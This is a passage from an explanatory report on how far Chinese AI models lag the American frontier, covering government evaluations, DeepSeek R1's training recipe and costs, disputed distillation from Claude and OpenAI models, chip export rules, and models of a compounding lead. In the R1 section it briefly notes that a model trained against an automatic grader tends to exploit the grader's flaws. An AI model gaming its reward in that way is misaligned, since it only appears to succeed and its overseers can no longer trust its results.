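The measured lag also depends on how CAISI chose to weight the tests. It gave the five areas equal weight and divided each area's weight equally among its tests. V4 Pro did worst on the only security test, the only puzzle test and one of the two software tests, which together carried half the total weight. If all nine tests had counted equally, those three would have carried a third of the weight, and the lag would probably have been shorter. Weighting the areas equally is reasonable if the aim is to measure a broad range of skills.

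### GLM-5.2: about six months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That lag was two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, the secret software test, scoring 41.7% against V4 Pro's 43.8% and GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Its maths and science scores were also within about two points of V4 Pro's.

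Some of the improvement came from security, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the CTF-Archive tasks, compared with V4 Pro's 32%. CAISI had also changed the set of tests, dropping the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and adding ExploitBench, another security test. The drop from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding but disagreed that it was close to Opus 4.8, which led it by 12 points on SWE-Bench and 19 on PortBench. The older Opus 4.6 also did significantly better than GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

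### A government grading a rival

These evaluations are open to two objections. Outsiders can't inspect a secret test, so they can't tell whether PortBench contains faulty tasks or favours American models. The tester also belongs to a government that is competing with China. Lutnick, whose department oversees the tester, presented the September 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

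CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out dropping a test because DeepSeek did well on it, but CAISI could still have chosen tests on which American models were already known to be strong. To check that it was running V4 Pro correctly, CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and ran the model on cloud machines it controlled, so a faulty outside host can't explain the eight-month lag.

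CAISI took similar care with GLM-5.2, asking all its maths questions in a format supplied by Z.ai because scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, such as that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

One of CAISI's choices did help the American models. For GLM-5.2, it compared capability with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse security tasks. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public could not use those versions, so GLM-5.2's lag behind what the public could use may have been shorter on security tasks.

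Testers outside the American government have found similar lags, which is the best reason to believe the broad result. PortBench alone would be much weaker evidence. The eight held-out benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis, none of which came from CAISI, showed a lag of eight to ten months.

### Computer security

The lag in computer security is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a capable model. After that, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

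The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models released in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The shorter end of that range comes from 70 brief tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as American models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar in security skills to Opus 4.6, again a lag of about four months.

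The lag was longer on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model has to complete up to 32 steps in order, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was longer than the seven months at the top of AISI's range. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has few of them, and says a model that stalls may lack either security skill or the ability to plan over a long task.

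Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported that K3 completed 17 of the simulation's 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole simulation in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

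The difference was larger on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% on average for the leading American models. The American models reached the test's highest level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 reached it on none. K3 also scored below the 40.7% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, which was almost three months old by then, so K3's lag on this test was probably at least that long. ExploitBench is public, so unfamiliar questions alone do not explain K3's weakness there.

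Moonshot's own results did not show K3's weakness in computer security because none of the 35 benchmarks it published tested security. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The Decoder suggests distillation as one possible reason why K3 was so much weaker at security.

Z.ai did publish security results for its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of security tests. As with V4 Pro, an outside tester found a lag of more than half a year where the developer's figures had suggested near-equality.

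Epoch's October figure of a six-to-seven-month gap is longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2's basic security skills. The testers used different tasks, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models fell further behind over the summer. But American models had made some of their largest gains in security in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match them.

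### Long software tasks

The research organisation METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, to estimate each model's task length, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2025 METR concluded that DeepSeek's latest models were similar to the American frontier of late 2024. The lags below use METR's published estimates and are measured from the American models with task lengths just above and just below that of each Chinese model.

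| Chinese model | Task length | Nearest American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 (18), o1-preview (22) | 3.5 to 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 minutes | o1-preview (22), Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (29) | 3.0 to 4.3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (29), o1 (39) | 5.7 to 7.2 months |

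Chinese models had been much further behind before V3. Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, could handle tasks of about five minutes, slightly shorter than those GPT-4 could handle eighteen months earlier. Yet on Epoch's index it was already level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which METR estimated 18 minutes. Evidently, a model could catch up at answering questions well before it caught up at long tasks.

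The estimates for individual models are rough. METR's interval for R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which is consistent with a lag of about one to eleven months, although the lag is somewhat less uncertain than that range suggests because models tested on the same tasks share some of the error. METR also spent only about one working day per model finding good settings, less than it had for some earlier models, so it may have underestimated the Chinese models.

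In November 2025 METR added Kimi K2 Thinking, whose task length was a little under an hour. This was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released more than eight months earlier than K2 Thinking. METR's results agree with the 17-benchmark analysis that the lag was shortest around R1 and then grew, but they aren't fully independent support because METR's test is one of the 17.

These results do not cover Chinese models released in 2026. The log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, lists six American releases after Claude Opus 4.5 but no Chinese model after K2 Thinking. METR says it has limited capacity. For an open model, it also has to find a reliable host that will not store its secret tasks.

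### Research maths and furniture

Chinese models nearly matched US models in school maths competitions, but not on research-level problems. When Kimi K3 came out, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, so scaling01's comparison implies a lag of more than seven months. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2 Pro, has access to FrontierMath problems, and any advantage the model gained from that access would make K3's lag look longer.

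The same doubt doesn't apply to a test that Epoch AI published in September 2026, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

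## How Chinese developers follow: published methods, open weights and distillation

Chinese developers have mostly stayed within about a year of the American frontier while spending far less on computing. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and the Shanghai developer MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They could do this partly because following costs less than leading. The leader has to find out what works, and some of that knowledge reaches its rivals whether or not it wants to share it.

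### What a follower gets from the leader

Followers first learn from a rival's successful release that the goal can be reached. A laboratory testing a new idea may spend months and millions of dollars on something that was never going to work, and the release removes most of that risk. Epoch AI calls this a "four-minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon broke once one man had done so.

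Followers also pick up methods from papers, product announcements and how a model behaves. A few hints can be enough. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public.

A follower can skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from the leader's weights, if the leader publishes them. If the leader offers its model only as a service, a follower can still collect the model's answers and train on them, which is called distillation.

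Finally, researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, including which experiments failed. This probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and says the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

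### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek-R1, which took 130 days to match OpenAI's o1-preview on Epoch's index, is the best-documented case of a Chinese model following an American one. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning, so rivals knew which approach to pursue.

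OpenAI did not publish the training method or the data, and it hid the model's full written reasoning from users. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* suggests why: a fairly small number of reasoning examples is enough to turn an ordinary language model into a competent reasoning model.

DeepSeek therefore had to work out for itself what to reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two plausible approaches that failed. The first was to grade every step of the model's reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was right, and a model trained to score well with an automatic grader tends to find ways to exploit its flaws. The second was to search through possible continuations of an answer, as a Go program searches through moves. But text has far more possible continuations than Go has moves, and the team could not train a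 good enough model to evaluate partial answers.

What worked was simpler. DeepSeek rewarded the model for getting the final answer right and let it reason however it liked.

DeepSeek could move quickly because it already had most of the parts. It had developed its reinforcement-learning algorithm in earlier work on maths, and it had just finished DeepSeek-V3, the model it would train to reason. Epoch AI judged that most of the difficulty was in getting a strong, cheap and fast model to start from. After o1's release, every laboratory knew which approach to pursue, but few were in a position to produce a similar model within four months.

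### The reinforcement-learning recipe

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards alone. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem or a programming exercise, and have it write 16 attempts.
2. Score each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a further reward for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
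3. Work out how much better or worse each attempt did than the other 15.
4. Adjust the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once.

The third step uses the formula

advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Without the reward for format, four right attempts out of 16 give an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

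The starting model matters so much because a weak one almost never produces a right answer to a hard question, which leaves the training nothing to strengthen. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no real improvement on AIME, a school maths competition. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters, and V3 has 671 billion.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, and its answers grew much longer. It began to recheck its work without any examples to imitate, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

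However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked answers, keeping only correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, trained V3 on the whole set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

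This extra work barely changed R1's AIME score, which ended at 79.8% (OpenAI reported 79.2% for o1), but it raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of how much people would like a model's answers, from 53.6% to 92.3%. R1 was still well behind o1 at recalling facts, scoring 30% on SimpleQA to o1's 47%.

### What R1 cost

R1 became famous for being cheap, and people have quoted its cost as $294,000 and as about $6 million. Both figures are real but cover different things. The table is based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each of DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips.

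| Stage | Chip hours | Cost | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training V3 on text | 2.66 million | $5.3 million | Epoch AI, from DeepSeek's data |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | DeepSeek |
| Producing the example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 | DeepSeek |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | DeepSeek |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, the cost of turning V3 into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of roughly $6 million for V3 itself. Teaching the model to reason therefore took only about 5% of the total chip time.

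Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of training its models. Epoch AI found no evidence of this, and thought V3's training cost was, if anything, high for a model of its design. Before DeepSeek published its figure for R1's extra training, Epoch had guessed about $1 million. The official figure was lower, but not implausibly so.

Both figures leave out much of the cost of developing R1, including salaries, failed approaches and the experiments DeepSeek ran to choose its settings, some of them on a smaller model with older chips. These costs can exceed the cost of the final run. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai both used much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, even though both were following other developers. A company that read DeepSeek's paper could avoid some of that expense, because DeepSeek reported what failed as well as what worked.

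V3's efficient training also shows that DeepSeek was doing more than copying. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing power to train and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better methods, several of which DeepSeek had invented and published during 2024.

### Six smaller models

DeepSeek released six smaller models along with R1. It made them by training four of Alibaba's open Qwen models and two of Meta's open Llama models on R1's 800,000 examples, without using reinforcement learning.

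Guo and colleagues also compared two Qwen models, each with 32 billion parameters. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so that it had to learn to reason by itself, and trained the other to imitate R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, imitating R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
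| Llama 70B, imitating R1 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, imitating R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% |

Distillation scored almost 26 points higher than reinforcement learning on AIME and took far less compute. The 800,000 examples used for distillation come to about 4.3 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. A developer with a decent model and a good teacher model could by then catch up at competition maths with little effort.

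The gain was narrower than the AIME column suggests. The smallest Qwen model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA's science questions, which need more knowledge. R1 was also unusually easy to learn from because anyone could copy its reasoning. A developer imitating o1 would have seen only the answers and a summary of the reasoning, so followers can probably learn less from a closed model than this experiment indicates.

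### How an open release spreads an advance

According to Scientific American, people had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's licence let them modify the model and sell the result.

The six smaller models show how mixed the origins of open models had become. To make the Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek took weights that Meta had trained in the United States and trained them further on reasoning that a Chinese model produced. Perplexity, an American search company, built on a Chinese model in turn. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship.

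Methods can spread through published research even when developers don't release their models' weights. Most language models compare each new word with all the earlier ones, which becomes slow in long texts. In late 2024 researchers published Gated Delta Networks, a design that needs less computation and builds on an earlier one called Mamba. According to Interconnects, Chinese and American developers then used similar designs. Moonshot developed its own variant for Kimi K3, and Alibaba adopted a related design for Qwen. In the United States, the non-profit institute Ai2 used Gated Delta Networks in its Olmo Hybrid model, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models mix old and new designs in a similar way. Within two years, some of the best models in both countries used an idea that owed much to university research.

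R1 also changed how other Chinese companies released their models. Baidu had been committed to closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Openness helps Chinese developers catch up with one another. Its effect on the gap between China and the United States is less clear, because OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Alibaba can, and they have more chips to test the ideas on.

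### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. American companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who train on a competitor's model without permission, which breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service.

OpenAI began complaining privately about this shortly after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). It said it had detected new methods for disguising the practice. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

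Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to reply to politically sensitive questions |
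| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |

The companies wanted more than answers to copy. DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces the kind of example that American developers try to hide. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

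Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment and account details and, in Moonshot's case, data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies and used the post to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. But its claims are specific, and falsely accusing named firms would be risky for it.

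Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, more than 20 times the size of the example set used to train the small Qwen models to reason. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it collected a little over one billion tokens, about a quarter the size of that set. On these figures, DeepSeek took the least from Claude, though it attracted most of the public suspicion.

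Anthropic's post includes no response from the accused companies. DeepSeek had already denied an earlier version of the charge, that R1 had learned from rivals' outputs, in documents that accompanied the *Nature* paper, Scientific American reported. Guo and colleagues say that V3's basic training used only ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

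DeepSeek also tested its reinforcement learning on a small Qwen maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so the model could not have already learned from o1's output. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's output. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek never used OpenAI's outputs in making R1, and it has no bearing on what DeepSeek did with Claude afterwards.

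Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 only "to a relatively small degree", if Moonshot used it at all. Epoch AI cites his view that 100 billion distilled tokens could still meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. It also cites his point that reasoning across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do for itself.

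That seems about right, though the evidence is indirect. Imitation helps most when the teacher is far ahead, as R1 was of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, but K3 was only months behind any teacher it could have had. However, Anthropic says Moonshot was collecting examples of agent tasks, coding and vision, and K3 is strong at agent tasks and coding but weak at computer security. Distillation may well have improved K3 at the first two. But Moonshot's customers also want coding agents, so it would have concentrated on those skills anyway.

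### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Epoch AI asked whether techniques like these can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. By its test, a technique must help the laboratory with less computing power more than the one with more. If both can use it, both improve and the tenfold gap remains.

Inventing better methods does not pass this test, because trying out ideas takes computing power and some inventions help larger models more. A shortage of chips may push researchers to be frugal and take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek's inventions are impressive. But the designs behind modern language models, and reasoning models themselves, came from Google and OpenAI. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods turn computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's. Canceling a tenfold gap in computing power would take two and a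 half improvements of that size, none of them available to the leaders.

Copying the leader's methods helps more, but it takes time. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own. Epoch AI estimates that a typical large training run takes about three months, and the leader would keep improving its models during that time. R1 was quicker because DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours and the training of R1 another 80, less than 12 days in total. Followers should therefore catch up faster when they can add an advance to an existing model than when they have to train a new, larger one.

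Distillation comes closest to passing the test, because the trailing laboratory has more to learn. Epoch thinks it could cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch's evidence is patchy. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the small models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require broad factual knowledge.

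If the computing power needed to reach a given level falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's supply would have to wait about 20 months before it could match today's best model. If distillation cuts the requirement three- or fourfold, the wait falls to between eight and ten months. Growth in the follower's own supply of chips would shorten it further. These are rough estimates based on guesses, but the wait with distillation is close to the six to ten months measured in most careful tests.

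Epoch concluded in April 2026 that Chinese developers probably could not make up for their whole disadvantage and that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Kimi K3 came out three months later and was closer to the frontier than most people expected. Interconnects took this as a sign that Chinese laboratories get much more out of their money, and said readers should think it more likely that China could take the lead. But K3 was still four or five months behind on the ECI, so it does little to refute Epoch's conclusion.

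Some of the followers' advantages will shrink as they succeed. Interconnects notes that Chinese companies could devote more of their chips to training because they had fewer customers to serve, but demand after K3's launch was so high that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers. A Chinese company that reached the frontier would also have to pay for its own failed experiments and would have no stronger model to learn from. Engineering skill is the advantage most likely to last, but the leaders have plenty of it too.

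### What could slow following

Chinese developers could stop sharing their models. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Such a move would hurt smaller Chinese companies more than Alibaba, because the smaller companies would lose a strong model to build on. By July the trend had reversed, with Alibaba promising to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 and President Xi Jinping publicly committing China to open-source AI in the same week. The commitment may weaken if Chinese companies find enough paying customers that they no longer need the publicity from open releases.

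American companies could make distillation harder. Anthropic has built systems to spot suspicious patterns of questions, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing information with other laboratories. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. Blocking distillation is difficult because resellers hide distillation requests among genuine ones and replace banned accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

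A Reuters report of 17 November, Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), says Chinese use of distillation is broadening and could undercut American limits on chip sales. A surer defence would be for American companies to withhold their best models from the public or sell them only to trusted customers. That would cost them a lot of revenue, so they are unlikely to do it merely to slow down Moonshot.

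The US government has acted on chips instead. Chinese developers could not legally import Nvidia's best processors, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the rule and the crackdown on distillation together threatened methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

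Restrictions on chips and on distillation reinforce each other. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation. DeepSeek's accounts suggest the imitation itself is cheap, since producing the 800,000 examples took only $10,000 worth of chip time. The expensive parts are training the large model that does the imitating and then running reinforcement learning on it, and a developer without enough chips can do neither.

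The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported a week after the rule took effect that the two restrictions were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and a flagship model from DeepSeek. A week is too short for a chip rule to have had much effect by itself, so the companies may have lost access earlier or slowed down in anticipation.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The information came from unnamed sources, and a total loss is the worst case, since the rule allows for licences.

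Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every Moonshot model comes out five months behind a steadily advancing American frontier. With six months between releases, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model resets it, and averages eight. With 12 months between releases, it grows to 17 and averages 11. Other Chinese developers' models would fill some of the gaps, but the same rule applies to their data centres.

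## Whether the measurements show leads compounding or eroding

So far the American lead over China has neither compounded nor steadily eroded. China's lag fell sharply in the spring of 2024 and has since mostly varied between three and eight months. This is weak evidence about the future, because most people who expect the lead to compound expect that to happen once AI does much of AI research, and before 2026 AI did little of it.

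### How a lead could compound

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a compounding lead in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. His argument starts from the idea that AI systems will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers. The chapter "From AGI to Superintelligence" estimates that automated research could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. That gain would equal at least a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

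The same delay would then represent much more progress. If research ran at ten times its old pace, a country six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress. Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

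He also values a lead because it gives a country time to be careful. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its systems were safe. He expects that a country only two months ahead would keep racing for fear of being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner thought the United States' lead would depend on security. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, argues that American companies' unpublished methods could soon be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, if they stayed secret. By his estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, so those secrets would amount to a lead of two to four years. He expected "far more divergence" between countries, and between closed and open models, unless the secrets leaked. He warned that without much better security, they would leak within one to two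 years.

His worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would disappear.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could grow even if AI progress was gradual and spread among many developers. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough several times since the Industrial Revolution. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI sped up technological progress 10 to 100 times, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years would be enough.

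Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead. Every project can use all published innovations, plus any it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most innovations discovers new ones fastest, so the leader's stock of secret innovations grows faster than any other project's, even though the other projects together discover more. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because they depend on people and institutions that AI would not speed up much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in this way at 30% or more.

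He later withdrew a central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A competitor that discovers 100 ideas a year needs three years to match a secret stock of 300, while one that discovers 1,000 a year needs less than four months. A general speed-up therefore shortens the time lead that a fixed stock of secrets provides.

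Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies on its own secrets, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the delay shrinks greatly.

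Kokotajlo concluded that a leader responsible for only a small share of all progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead through such a speed-up. But he thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start might still gain a decisive advantage. The case is stronger for a country than for a company. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose view of gradual progress Kokotajlo was answering, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

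One reader asked Kokotajlo whether world power would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and he replied that it might. The gap in scores between American and Chinese models is closer to a lead in ideas, while the lag in months is a lead in time. If military advantage depends on the gap in capability, the American advantage can grow as both countries progress faster, even if China stays exactly six months behind.

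### A simple equation for leader and follower

The equation below is an illustration, and its numbers are round figures chosen to give a lag of about seven months. The best American score rises by *a* points a year. The best Chinese score rises by *b* points a year from Chinese developers' own work, plus *k* points for every point by which they trail, because a developer that is further behind has more to copy. So

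yearly change in the score gap = a − b − k × (score gap)

The gap stops changing when copying makes up for the difference in the two countries' own progress. At that point

score gap = (a − b) / k

lag in years = (a − b) / (ka)

With *a* = 14, *b* = 7 and *k* = 0.86, Chinese developers make half as much progress from their own work as American developers do, and their lag settles at about eight points, or seven months. The table shows what happens when each number changes.

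| Case | a | b | k | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 | 7 | 0.86 | 8.1 points | 7.0 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 28 | 7 | 0.86 | 24.4 points | 10.5 months |
| Both double their own pace | 28 | 14 | 0.86 | 16.3 points | 7.0 months |
| Both double, and copying does too | 28 | 14 | 1.72 | 8.1 points | 3.5 months |
| Secrecy halves copying | 14 | 7 | 0.43 | 16.3 points | 14.0 months |
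| Secrecy ends copying | 14 | 7 | 0 | Grows by 7 points a year | Grows by 6 months a year |

If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows by half but the score gap triples. If both countries' own research speeds up equally, the lag stays the same and the score gap doubles, as in Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars.

In this equation, the lag cannot exceed 1/*k* years, or 14 months when *k* is 0.86, however fast the leader improves. This limit holds because the equation assumes that a follower twice as far behind can copy twice as much. A lead in months can grow without limit only if that assumption fails, which could happen because of secrecy or a shortage of chips, since trying out each new method takes computing power. If Chinese developers could never gain more than ten points a year from copying, a leader improving by 28 points a year would extend its lead by 11 points every year.

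How far secrecy could reduce copying is uncertain. Aschenbrenner points out that quantitative trading firms keep their methods secret, even though an employee could give away the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation. He thinks only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the important details of a breakthrough. RAND, a research organisation, is less optimistic in its report on protecting such methods, because research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. This makes them far harder to contain than a model's weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded places.

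The equation also implies that if American progress sped up, the lag would at first shrink and only later grow. If the American pace suddenly doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the score gap would start to grow immediately. But the backward-looking lag would fall from seven months to just under six during the first half-year. Chinese developers would speed up because they had more to copy, and they would still be passing levels that American models had reached at the old, slower pace. The lag would take almost ten months to return to seven, and two years to reach nine.

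### What the lag did

The lag should grow if the lead is compounding, shrink if catching up gets easier over time, and stay about the same if Chinese developers speed up whenever American ones do.

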